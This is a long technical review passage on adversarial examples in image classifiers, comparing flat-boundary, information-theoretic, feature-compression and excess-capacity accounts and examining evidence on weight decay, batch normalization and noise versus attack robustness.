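Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the relabelling experiment works without any perturbation. He trained a network briefly, until it was about 63% accurate, and collected the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong. A new network trained only on those photographs, with the first network's wrong predictions as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network learned, and that the relabelling experiment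 is a special case of this.

Ilyas and colleagues reply that passing on useful features is exactly what they meant, and that Wallace's account can't explain why Nakkiran's images teach a new network nothing useful. That seems right, but Wallace's result still matters for the 2018 reading because it shows that a network can learn something about a class from unaltered pictures that don't belong to it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recognizes both kinds of attack and uses the name "adversarial bugs" only for those that don't directly use non-robust features.

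The attack in the 2018 paper is close to the standard one in Nakkiran's comparison, which often did transfer, so the attacked street numbers plausibly gained real features of their targets, perhaps visible ones at strong settings. Testing this would require, in addition to the curve, measuring how often a separately trained network also returns the target for the attacked images, and asking people who don't know the targets to read the digits. Only the people's answers bear on whether a 3 has become a 4 in the ordinary sense.

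### When the true label leaks into the image

The path from the label to the prediction can also make a network look more accurate than it is. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on both clean and attacked ImageNet photographs, a common defence known as adversarial training. When they used a one-step attack for both training and testing, the network was much more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones.

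The attack changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down depending on which raises the loss for the true label, so the pattern of changes depends on that label. Kurakin and colleagues believe that the network learned to predict the label from this pattern, an effect they call label leaking. It disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks such as BIM, presumably because their perturbations vary more and are harder to predict.

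The street-number networks had not trained on attacked images, so they could not have learned such a code. Instead, the attacker put the label into the image by steering the network to an answer that depended on that label. Both effects require an attacker who knows the true label, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the network's most likely label instead.

That change would remove the second path from the 2018 curves. If the fixed-target attack moved every image to one digit above the network's original prediction, it would only relabel the predictions one-to-one. Label information would therefore return to its clean value of 2.50 or 2.75 bits instead of reaching 3.2. Accuracy would end slightly above zero, at about 1% for the network with 90% clean accuracy, because the shift would correct images originally classified as one digit too low.

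## Why does a small adversarial perturbation do as much damage as far larger Gaussian noise?

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and a disturbance changes the label when it moves an image across a boundary between regions. An attacker can aim a perturbation straight at the nearest boundary. Gaussian noise has a random direction, and in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary. Most of the noise therefore moves the image along the boundary, so the noise must be far larger to push the image across.

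### How much of the noise points at the boundary

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts each coordinate by about σ, so the noise has a length of about σ√n. But it shifts the image by only about σ along any one direction chosen beforehand, such as the direction of the nearest boundary. A greyscale street-number image has 1,024 pixels, so the noise is about 32 times as long as its component towards or away from the boundary.

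Suppose the boundary near the image is flat and lies at distance d. The classifier makes an error when the noise moves the image more than d in that one direction, which happens with probability e = Φ(−d/σ), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution as before. Solving for d gives the distance from the error rate:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(e)

An attacker who knows the direction needs a perturbation only slightly longer than d. Noise that causes errors at rate e is therefore longer than the attack by a factor of √n / (−Φ⁻¹(e)):

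| Error rate under noise | Noise length ÷ attack length, 1,024 inputs | Noise length ÷ attack length, 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 (20.3 dB) | 126 (42.0 dB) |
| 1% | 13.8 (22.8 dB) | 167 (44.4 dB) |
| 10% | 25.0 (27.9 dB) | 303 (49.6 dB) |
| 30% | 61.0 (35.7 dB) | 740 (57.4 dB) |

The right-hand column is for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks. In the 1% row, the attack always causes an error, while the much larger noise causes one only 1% of the time. At a single flat boundary, noise of any strength causes errors at most 50% of the time, because half of all random directions lead away from the boundary.

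These figures use the usual decibel scale. On the 2018 scale, the 22.8 dB gap shrinks to 21.7 dB if the attack's SNR is 40 dB on the usual scale, and to 16.1 dB if it is 20 dB.

### Are real boundaries flat enough?

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a similar relation for slightly curved boundaries. It also covers a "semi-random" case between noise and attack, in which an attacker looks for the shortest successful perturbation that uses only k randomly chosen directions. With high probability, this perturbation is about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted attack. Pure noise is the case k = 1, where the factor is √n. In the flat-boundary formula, noise of that length causes errors 16% of the time.

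Being able to combine even a few directions helps an attacker a great deal. With one random direction for every hundred input dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long as an unrestricted attack. In one demonstration, the attacker could only combine faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which gave about one direction for every 228 input dimensions. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

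The proof assumes a limit on the boundary's curvature. Fawzi and colleagues measure how sharply a boundary bends by the largest ball that fits against it at every point, on either side, without crossing it. The curvature is 1 divided by the ball's radius, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. To meet their condition, the radius must be at least 5n/k times the image's distance from the boundary. For pure noise on a 1,024-pixel image, that is more than 5,000 times the distance. The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, so sharp corners where three regions meet do not violate it. A boundary that fails the condition may still behave as predicted.

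They tested the prediction on 1,000 images for each of four networks, two small ones for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet. With k at one hundredth of n, the shortest perturbations they found were on average 4% to 10% longer than √(n/k) predicts. That is a close match, but they report no averages for smaller k. They show pure noise on only one photograph, of a cauliflower, which a network classified as an artichoke once the noise was plainly visible. They also drew two-dimensional slices in which the decision boundaries looked nearly straight. The curvature in those slices met the condition for k of about n/1,000, but pure noise on an ImageNet photograph corresponds to k = 1, or n/150,528.

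In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found, for each of many images, the level of pure Gaussian noise at which a network made errors 1% of the time. They compared this level with the distance to the nearest error, which they searched for with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack similar to BIM. This search may miss a nearer error and so overestimate the distance. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 predicts an error at distance 0.23. The noise itself has a length of 5.54, 24 times that distance.

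Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts, both for ordinary networks and those trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from the line most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close, given how often networks misclassify noisy images.

The flat-boundary prediction fits single images less neatly. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. If the poodle boundary were flat, it would be 0.246 from the photograph, and a targeted attack found it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack reached another class, the indri (a kind of lemur), at 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of the noisy copies on the indri side. Ford and colleagues don't report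 what share were classified as indris, but if it was small, that boundary must bend sharply.

They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't require flat boundaries. If a classifier gets a share e < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies wrong, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(e) of an error. A flat boundary gives the greatest possible median distance to an error at that error rate. The median distances for the five networks they measured were close to this limit.

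The theorem covers the noisy copies but not the clean image at their centre. In principle, a classifier could have an error-free ball around each clean image and still misclassify noisy copies that land outside it. Ford and colleagues found one network that may work like this. Adversarial training on MNIST had made it more tolerant of small attacks but no more accurate on noisy images, which they attribute to a boundary that isn't close to flat.

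In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) later used a controlled visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors mostly lay near that boundary, on images that people also found harder. Adversarial errors lay almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to images that the task itself could produce cut the number of adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. So an attacker often reaches a boundary that the network has put in the wrong place. The flat-boundary formula predicts the distance to that boundary but doesn't explain why the network put it there.

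Training with noise does not eliminate errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images, but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

### Did the image lose the information, or did the classifier?

The distance to one network's decision boundary doesn't show whether a disturbance removed the image's evidence about the label or the classifier failed to use evidence that was still there.

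*Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (Yi, Mudumbai and Xu, 2020) studies an attack that works only by removing information about the label. The attacker knows both the label and the data, and chooses a perturbation with average squared length at most D to minimize the mutual information between the label and the perturbed data. The attack isn't designed against a particular classifier, so the loss of information affects every classifier that uses the data. This attacker would not use the fixed-target attack, because that attack preserves the information.

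When a quantity U is normally distributed with variance a², and the data are U plus independent normal noise with variance s², the best perturbation is also normally distributed. It partly cancels U and partly reinforces the noise already present.

For example, with a² = 0.7, s² = 0.1 and D = 0.1, the data contain 1.5 bits about U before the attack, and their formula gives 0.60 bits after it. Independent noise with the same D would leave 1.08 bits. It would need 4.4 times the power (6.5 dB more) to do as much damage as the attack. This gap is much smaller than the 22.8 dB in the flat-boundary calculation because the data here are a single number, so none of the noise is spread over other directions.

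The gap widens when many inputs carry the same signal. Suppose each of 1,024 inputs is an exact copy of U. An attack with a tenth of the signal's power can shift all the copies together, which leaves ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits. Independent noise largely averages out over the copies, so it would need about 34 times the attack's norm, or 30.6 dB more power, to reduce the information to the same level. Even an ideal receiver can therefore tolerate much stronger noise than attacks, so a wide gap between two information curves doesn't prove that the classifier is badly designed.

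The absolute size of the attack is more informative. In this example, the attack would need as much power as the signal (0 dB) to remove all the information. If it were 40 dB weaker than the signal, the data would still contain 6.6 bits about U. If an image has similar redundancy and a network fails at 40 dB, most of the loss must occur in the network.

Yi, Mudumbai and Xu argue that redundant data are harder to attack. In one experiment, they formed n random linear combinations of 50 independent normal variables and kept D fixed. The information that survived the attack rose about twentyfold as n went from 5 to 45, and by about a third as n went from 55 to 95. The first increase overstates the effect of redundancy, because until n reaches 50 each new combination also adds new information about the variables. The signal's total power also grows with n, so an attack with fixed D becomes weaker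 relative to the signal. At a fixed SNR, the attack on exact copies of U leaves 1.66 bits whether there are ten copies or a thousand.

Wang, Aeron and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory*, connect this kind of attack to the best possible classifier. They describe a game in which a classifier assigns probabilities to the labels and an attacker tries to raise its cross-entropy. Write Z for the perturbed input. They prove that

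min over classifiers of max over attacks (cross-entropy) = max over attacks H(Y|Z)

The attack that leaves the least information about the label therefore determines the lowest loss that any classifier can guarantee. This result requires that the set of permitted attacks be closed and convex, and that the attacker be able to randomize.

Their example has three equally likely inputs, 0, 2 and 4, each with its own label. The attacker may move each input by at most 1. With a fixed rule, the attacker can move both 0 and 2 to 1, which leaves 0.92 of the original 1.58 bits. If the attacker instead moves 0 to 1, 4 to 3, and 2 to either 1 or 3 by coin toss, only 0.67 bits remain.

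This limit is the unavoidable part of a real network's worst-case loss, and any loss above it is due to the network. Calculating the limit for street numbers would require the full distribution of such images, which nobody has. For small perturbations, people's answers give simpler evidence, as they did for the noisy photographs.

### The feature compression account

Xie and colleagues proposed that classifiers are fragile because they compress their input, and *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea. An image contains many redundant signs of its label, but a classifier can do well on clean images by basing its decision on a few numbers computed from it. An attacker then has to change only those numbers.

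The simplest model computes M features from n inputs with a random linear map. The clean examples of different classes lie well apart. The ideal classifier accepts any image within a radius r of a clean example. The compressed classifier accepts any image whose features match those of some point within that radius.

Take 1,024 inputs, 64 features and a radius of 10, with the nearest clean example of another class 100 away. For an image that is itself a clean example, their theorem gives approximately these lengths:

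| Length needed to | All 1,024 inputs | 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| reach the other class by attack | 90 | 15 |
| leave the original class by attack | 10 | 10 |
| leave the original class by random noise | 10 | 40 |

Compression makes the targeted attack six times shorter. It doesn't make it any easier to push the image out of its own class. There, the gap between noise and attack opens because the compressed classifier tolerates more noise. The claim that compression causes fragility therefore rests on the targeted case. (In this model, an image far from every clean example gets no label at all, whereas a real network always returns one.)

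For any differentiable feature map, even a nonlinear one, the worst tiny perturbation changes the features by at least √(n/M) times as much as a random one of the same length does on average, where n is the number of input values and M is the number of features. This theorem applies to the features, not the returned label. The lower limit depends on which layer counts as the features. For the street-number network, it is 10 (20 dB) for the ten scores and only 2 (6 dB) for the 256 numbers before them. Since the actual ratio can be larger, the theorem alone doesn't predict how far apart two information curves will be.

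The experiments in *Trust but Verify* mainly test a way of detecting attacks. One experiment ran DeepSpeech, a speech recognition program, on recordings of ten phrases from *A Tale of Two Cities*. The program transcribed most of them correctly or with small spelling errors, despite background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 28 dB. An adversarial perturbation at about 35 dB, with less than half the amplitude of that noise, made the program return "he travels the fastest who travels alone" for every phrase, with a letter missing in a few cases. The detector converted the transcript back into speech and compared it with the recording. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.06 for attacked recordings.

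The researchers trained small networks to predict a hidden square in the middle of a handwritten digit image from the pixels around it. The network trained on zeros had a mean squared error of 0.05 on real zeros. Its error was 0.22 to 0.41 on other digits that an attack had made the classifier label as 0. The attacked images still contained evidence against that label, but the classifier had not used it. This fits the compression account, but also any other account in which the classifier loses the information. None of the experiments varied the number of features.

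Some separate evidence supports the premise. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that when a network was trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, the features just before its last layer varied in far fewer directions than they could have. The result held when the training algorithm was changed. The paper links it to a small distance between the features and the decision boundary.

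*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes the vulnerability to too many features instead. A single unnecessary feature is enough to give an attacker a direction that changes the classifier's answer without changing the correct one. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could use few features and still include some unnecessary ones.

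*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reported that attacks of the same nominal size work better if the attacker applies them after the image is compressed. The paper argues that compressing an image shrinks the space around it in which the label stays the same. It doesn't test the feature compression account, because it changes the input and doesn't change the number of features.

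### What would separate the two accounts

The flat-boundary and compression accounts overlap. Near a flat boundary, the decision depends only on the distance to the boundary. This is compression to a single feature (M = 1), so the factor √(n/M) becomes √n. Replacing every pixel with a block of four copies would double √n and leave M unchanged, so both accounts predict that the gap would double.

The flat-boundary formula takes the error rate under noise as given, so it can't explain why a network fails on noisy pictures that people recognize easily. The compression account tries to explain why the boundary with another class is so close.

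A direct test would train networks on the same images, with equal clean accuracy but 4, 16 or 64 features in the last hidden layer. Researchers could then measure the ratio of the size of the noise that causes 1% errors to the size of the smallest successful attack. If the boundaries are flat, this ratio should stay near 13.8 for all three networks when each image has 1,024 input values. If the ratio depends on the number of features, it should roughly halve each time that number quadruples.

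Ford and colleagues' results favour the flat-boundary prediction so far, since ordinary and noise-trained networks both stayed close to the line. But their experiments did not vary the number of features. Anyone running the test would also have to check how many of the 64 features the network uses. If training leaves most of them nearly redundant, as the low-rank result suggests it might, the three networks could have almost the same effective M, and an unchanged ratio would not support either account.

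## Does a more gradual curve mean a more robust classifier?

Galloway and colleagues conclude that a network resists attacks better if its label information changes more gradually as the attack gets stronger. They compared two versions of the street-number network, one trained with weight decay and one without. Weight decay probably made the network more robust, but the shape of the curve is weak evidence of that.

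### What weight decay does

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the sum of the squared weights. In its usual form, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. Galloway and colleagues set both to 0.01, so each weight shrinks by 0.01% per step unless the updates from the training images offset the decay.

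Halving all ten scores would not change which one is highest for any image, so the labels and the information curve would stay the same. Weight decay can therefore change the curve only by changing which patterns the network uses.

In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), Galloway, Tanay and Taylor describe weight decay in linear models as a scaling of the loss, which can change the boundary that training finds. When scores are large, the loss is almost zero for any image well inside the correct region, so only images near the boundary influence training. When scores are small, every image has a noticeable loss, and the boundary depends more on the average difference between the classes. They report accuracy 40 percentage points higher than an earlier baseline, with a drop of 2.4 points on natural data.

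### The drop and the slope

Under the fixed-target attack, the two versions of the street-number network compare as follows:

| | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 90% | 94% |
| Label information on clean images (bits) | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Lowest label information under attack (bits) | about 2.0 | about 2.0 |
| Drop (bits) | about 0.50 | about 0.75 |

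Both networks fall to the same level, so the drop is smaller with weight decay only because that network starts lower. Galloway and colleagues nevertheless count the smaller drop in favour of weight decay.

That level also depends little on the network, because each prediction leaves about two candidate digits at the halfway point, whatever size of perturbation that takes. A network that made no mistakes on clean images would start at 3.2 bits and fall to about 2.2, the largest drop of the three, even if the attack had to be very large.

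Their other observation is that label information both falls and rises more gradually with weight decay. The simple model of the fixed-target attack, I(T;Y) = log₂ 10 − h(f), shows what the slope measures. If the share f of images moved depends on the attack strength s, the slope is

dI/ds = −f′(s) log₂[(1 − f(s))/f(s)]

The factor f′(s) is the share of images that change label per unit of strength. A steep curve means most images change label at nearly the same strength, whether that strength is low or high.

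Suppose network A's images change label at SNRs spread evenly from 40 down to 20 dB, and network B's from 20 down to 18 dB. B's curve is ten times as steep, but its least resistant image withstands as strong an attack as A's most resistant image.

A gradual decline is still useful to an engineer, because the first few extra mistakes give a warning before the system fails. But comparisons of robustness should use the attack strength needed to do a given amount of damage. In Galloway and colleagues' plots for the L-infinity attack, the curves for the network with weight decay lie further towards strong perturbations. This is some evidence for their conclusion, and better evidence than the slope, although the plots compare only one trained network of each kind.

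### Fooling images

Galloway and colleagues also compared the networks on "fooling images", which an attack builds out of noise. They started from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the training data's, and ran the L2 form of BIM towards each digit until the network gave that digit full confidence. The images made with the weight-decay network clearly showed the digits. Those made with the other network were still noisy and showed only some of the digits, faintly.

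Each network then classified the other's images. The weight-decay network's top two probabilities for the other network's images differed by only 28 percentage points on average. The network without weight decay classified the weight-decay network's images with full confidence.

This asymmetry may only reflect the size of the scores. Networks turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so larger scores give more extreme probabilities. With two candidate labels, multiplying the scores by ten widens a gap of 28 percentage points between their probabilities to 99.4. Weight decay tends to make scores smaller, so the network would be less confident about most images, including ordinary digits.

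The stopping rule could also explain part of the visual difference. A network with small scores needs a larger change to the image before it reaches full confidence, so the attack runs longer and adds more of the target digit to the image. A fairer comparison would stop both attacks at the same perturbation size and ask people who don't know the targets to identify the digits in the resulting images.

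Low confidence on noise is desirable in itself, and Galloway and colleagues list it among the things users want from a network. But label information does not measure confidence, so the fooling images test a different property from the curves.

### Rotations and deformations

Galloway and colleagues report similar trends when they rotated or warped the images, and weight decay again gave the better results. They expected rotation to cause some legitimate confusion because it also moves the neighbouring digits in a street-number image.

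They also examined ten warped images, not selected for their appearance. Warping had changed the network's label for all ten. They judged that either the network had low confidence in its new label or the digit really had changed. For instance, a 1 on a high-contrast background could pass for a 0 with square edges. They warn that a 100% success rate can therefore make a network look more vulnerable than it is.

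The warning is reasonable, but it depends on people looking at the images, because the curve alone could not have shown that the 1 had become ambiguous. Yet Galloway and colleagues claim that the curves reduce the need for human judgement in separating mistakes from ambiguous images.

### Better evidence for weight decay

Stronger support came a year later, in the group's study of batch normalization. Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels and trained fully connected networks on them, with and without weight decay. They then attacked the networks with 100 steps of L-infinity BIM, changing no pixel by more than 0.1. Weight decay raised accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 87.9% and accuracy under Gaussian noise from 93.8% to 95.9%, while lowering clean accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.6%. With digits of 84 by 84 pixels, weight decay raised accuracy under attack from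 47.6% to 87.9%.

These are large effects, and the study gives a standard error for each figure. It measures robustness as the loss of accuracy at a fixed perturbation size, a convention the 2018 paper criticized. The result supports the 2018 claim about weight decay, but the study did not test whether a gradual information curve predicts robustness.

Other ways of regularizing a network have done less. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy report that dropout, pretraining and averaging several models do not significantly reduce vulnerability. (Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.)

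### A curve is only as good as its attack

An attack curve shows what one attack achieved, and a better attack might do more damage at the same strength. In the 2019 study, Galloway and colleagues first attacked two larger street-number networks with 20 steps, each one twentieth of the maximum permitted change. Steps this small can change a pixel by the full permitted amount only if they all go in the same direction. Accuracy fell to 31.3% for one network and 15% for the other. With 20 steps of twice that size, in a different implementation, it fell to 27.1% and 10%. The gap between the two networks stayed near 17 points, so in this case the weaker attack still gave a fair comparison.

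A weak attack can only make a network look more accurate than it would be under the worst possible attack. Improving the attack can either raise or lower the label information curve, however, because label information recovers once the fixed-target attack has moved more than half the images. To measure the worst case in bits, a tester would need an attack that minimizes label information, which is how Yi and colleagues define an optimal attack.

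Vanishing gradients are a more serious problem, because they can stop an attack even when a nearby input would be misclassified. If the network already gives the true label a probability of almost 1, the gradient is close to zero and an untargeted attack may barely change the input. A targeted attack has the same problem later, when the target's probability approaches 1. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its score exceeds the others by about 17, and a network with large scores reaches that margin sooner.

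This may be why the gradients vanished in the 2018 network without weight decay. Galloway and colleagues mention the problem only because it kept the attacks from reaching the lowest SNRs. If it also weakened the attacks earlier, it would have made that network look more robust than it was. So it can't explain the advantage of weight decay, which may be larger than the curves show.

They argue that testing many kinds of disturbance exposes networks that only appear robust because their gradients are uninformative, or because they are suited to resisting one particular attack. This works only if some of the tests don't use gradients. BIM and the fooling images made with it use them, as does the warping algorithm, which builds on another gradient-based attack, DeepFool. Only Gaussian noise and the rotations can therefore expose the problem.

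Noise can help check whether BIM has found the nearest error. The flat-boundary formula predicts the size of the smallest successful attack from the error rate under noise, so if BIM needs a far larger perturbation than predicted, it has probably missed the nearest error. The check isn't conclusive, because Ford and colleagues found an adversarially trained network whose nearest errors seemed to be farther away than the formula predicts.

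A tester can also design an attack around a particular defence, called an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (NeurIPS 2020) showed that 13 recent defences were vulnerable to such attacks, so a defence can pass its designers' own tests and still be weak. Some reviewers questioned how systematically the defences were chosen, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. A flat information curve under one standard attack doesn't rule out this kind of weakness any more than a flat accuracy curve does.

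### Can a Gaussian curve stand in for an adversarial one?

Testing a network against noise takes much less computation than testing it against attacks, and it needs no gradients. Noise tests could conveniently stand in for attack tests if the networks that tolerate noise best also tolerated attacks best. The 2019 study tested networks against both noise and attacks, with and without batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training.

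Batch normalization takes each neuron's values over the current batch of images, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Galloway and colleagues argue that this removes useful differences in size between the network's responses, which makes it harder to tell clear images from ambiguous ones.

They trained VGG networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and also tested ready-made networks for ImageNet. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and by at most 0.01 on ImageNet. The noise's standard deviation was therefore about 17 times the attack limit on the first two datasets. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

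| Data and network | Batch normalization | Clean | Gaussian noise | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | No | 92.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | Yes | 94.5% | 78.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | No | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | Yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | No | 90.4% | 60.7% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Yes | 91.5% | 65.4% | 22.0% |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, batch normalization lowered accuracy under both noise and attack, so a tester could have chosen the more robust network by measuring accuracy under noise alone. This would have misled the tester for VGG-16 on ImageNet, where batch normalization raised accuracy under noise by almost 5 points but lowered it under attack by 11 points.

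VGG-16 was typical of the ImageNet networks. In three of the four pairs, the network with batch normalization did better under noise than the one without, though for VGG-11 the gain was less than a point. In all four pairs, the network with batch normalization did worse under attack, by 8.5 to 11 points.

Other designs also rank differently under noise and under attack. Of the 11 ImageNet networks in the study, AlexNet had the lowest accuracy under noise (41.4%) and the highest under attack (39.1%). Across all 11, the rank correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.2. Eleven networks are too few to establish a negative relationship, but this result gives no reason to use one test in place of the other.

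Galloway and colleagues suspected vanishing or misleading gradients because the ImageNet results differed between noise and attack. To check, they attacked one network and showed the altered photographs to another, so that the second network's gradients played no part. VGG-11 with batch normalization had 42.4% top-1 accuracy on photographs altered to fool the version without it. The version without batch normalization had 58.8% accuracy on photographs altered to fool the version with it. These results agree with those of the direct attacks.

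The same check gives a less clear result for deeper networks. Attacks made on VGG-11, with or without batch normalization, transferred better to networks that matched it in that respect. Averaged over attacks from both versions of VGG-11, accuracy was about 56% for VGG-19 both with and without batch normalization. Batch normalization may still have made VGG-19 more vulnerable to direct attack, but the transferred attacks don't confirm it.

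A change that makes a classifier less robust to one kind of random damage may not make it less robust to another. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 common types of image damage, batch normalization increased the error rate for every type of noise, at every level. For most of the other types, such as blur and weather effects, it was about as likely to help VGG8 as to hurt it. Galloway and colleagues suggest that noise spoils fine textures across the whole image, and that batch normalization may make networks rely more on those textures.

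Most of these tests measured accuracy at one noise level and one attack size, and the study says they are not a formal security evaluation. Complete information curves might agree better at other strengths, but a tester who has only the Gaussian curve can't know which strengths those would be.

### Information inside robust networks

A direct way to study robustness is to train a network for it and see how its information changes. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind *CausalAdv*, did this with adversarial training in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks by Mutual Information*. They trained ordinary and adversarial versions of a small network on MNIST and of larger ones on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs. For five layers in each network, they estimated how much information the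 layer's output T conveyed about the image X and about the label Y, using 5,000 images at a time.

The adversarially trained networks ended with lower estimates of both, on clean and attacked images. If higher information meant greater robustness, their estimates should have been higher. But these estimates are for whole layers, not for the returned label, and they depend heavily on the estimation method.

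One method adds Gaussian noise to a layer's output and uses the distances between the outputs for different images. If a network halved all its outputs, no information would be lost, since doubling them would restore the original values. The estimate would still fall, because the same noise would be larger relative to the distances. The other method, which sorts outputs into intervals, has a similar weakness. In an example with five outputs, the estimate is 0.97 bits if they fall into two intervals and 2.32 bits if each has its own.

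Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates partly describe the geometry of the outputs. Adversarially trained networks may simply place their outputs closer together. The estimates didn't always follow the data processing inequality from one layer to the next, which also suggests that they don't track the information the layers pass on.

Zhang and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to measuring an information curve. They damaged the images in two ways, at increasing strengths, and measured the information in the networks' layers. Cutting an image into patches and shuffling them mainly destroys shapes, while saturating its colours mainly destroys texture. In the last layer of the adversarially trained networks, information fell as the patches got smaller, but only slightly as saturation increased. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to texture, and their curves of label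 information were harder to interpret. They suggest that saturation removes evidence for the true class from a clean image, but evidence for the wrong class from an attacked one.

This use of the curves seems sounder than ranking networks by slope. Comparing the same network's curves for two kinds of image damage can show which parts of an image it depends on, even if neither curve measures overall robustness.

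### Does excess capacity make a network vulnerable?

The later work of Galloway's group turned from the label to the image, and to whether a network is fragile because it keeps too much information. A network has excess capacity in this sense if it can carry more information about the image than it needs for the label. For undisturbed images,

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y)

The last term is the information the output still gives about the image once the digit is known, such as the digit's slant or the background. This information does not help identify the digit, but an attacker might be able to use it.

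The 2019 study gave mixed evidence. Galloway and colleagues estimated I(X;T) for fully connected MNIST networks with different depths and batch sizes. The lowest value for any network with batch normalization was 4.26 bits. The digit accounts for at most 3.32 of these, so at least 0.94 bits were about something else. Networks without batch normalization were generally more robust and almost always had similar or lower values, which fits the idea of excess capacity.

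However, some networks with batch normalization had low I(X;T) but still resisted attacks poorly. Galloway and colleagues say this contradicts their initial hypothesis, and suggest that a network can also compress too much. If both too much and too little compression can make a network fragile, I(X;T) alone won't predict robustness.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, tested a more precise version of the idea. They studied the gap between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. A standard bound on this gap grows with the number of different functions the network could have learned. The paper replaces that number with one based on information, in three steps:

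1. There are roughly 2^H(X) typical images.
2. A network with internal representation Z treats some of them alike, in groups of about 2^H(X|Z).
3. The number of groups that the network distinguishes is therefore about 2^I(X;Z).

With N training images, the gap should then, with probability 1 − δ, be less than

√[ (2^I(X;Z) + log(1/δ)) / 2N ]

Each extra bit of I(X;Z) doubles the number of groups, so the network needs about twice as many training images for the same guarantee.

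Galloway and colleagues evaluated the bound on idealized networks with infinitely wide layers, for which they could calculate tight limits on I(X;Z). In one example, they trained a network on 500 satellite photographs to tell pasture from water. As they increased the regularization, which limits how closely the network fits its training data, the bound fell from 50% to 23% and then 15%. By the formula, these values correspond to about 8, 5.6 and 4.2 bits of information about the image. The gap on photographs with Gaussian noise also fell, from 38% to 19% and then 10%.

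The regularization changed both quantities, so the match, though striking, doesn't show that less information caused the greater tolerance. Galloway and colleagues also call it a coincidence that the gap under noise stayed below the bound, since they could have exceeded the bound by adding more noise. They emphasize the common trend instead.

The bound itself was less reliable on harder data. It should have held for about 95% of the networks. In two experiments, it held for all of the MNIST networks, but for only 44.5% and 27.0% of the SVHN networks and 59.3% and 68.0% of the CIFAR-10 networks. It was more reliable for the best-performing networks. When several features of the networks varied at once, it sometimes ranked the networks less well than a simpler baseline did.

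Other researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. *One Bit Matters* (2018) claims to prove that adversarial examples can't exist without redundant information, which fits the excess capacity account. But redundancy may not be enough to produce them, so a highly redundant network could still be robust. Xie and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples to compression.

These accounts may be compatible if robustness depends on which information the network keeps. A network could discard most of the redundant evidence for a digit, as Xie and colleagues suppose, and still keep background details that an attacker can exploit. Measuring only the total I(X;T) would not show which information the network kept.

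### Training networks to keep less

If excess information causes vulnerability, penalizing it during training should make a classifier more robust. The variational information bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues adds randomness to a layer and penalizes the information that the layer keeps about the image. Zhang and colleagues cite it as improving resistance to attacks compared with other forms of regularization. This improvement is harder to interpret because the added randomness also makes the gradients noisy, and an attack may fail for that reason alone unless it averages them over many runs.

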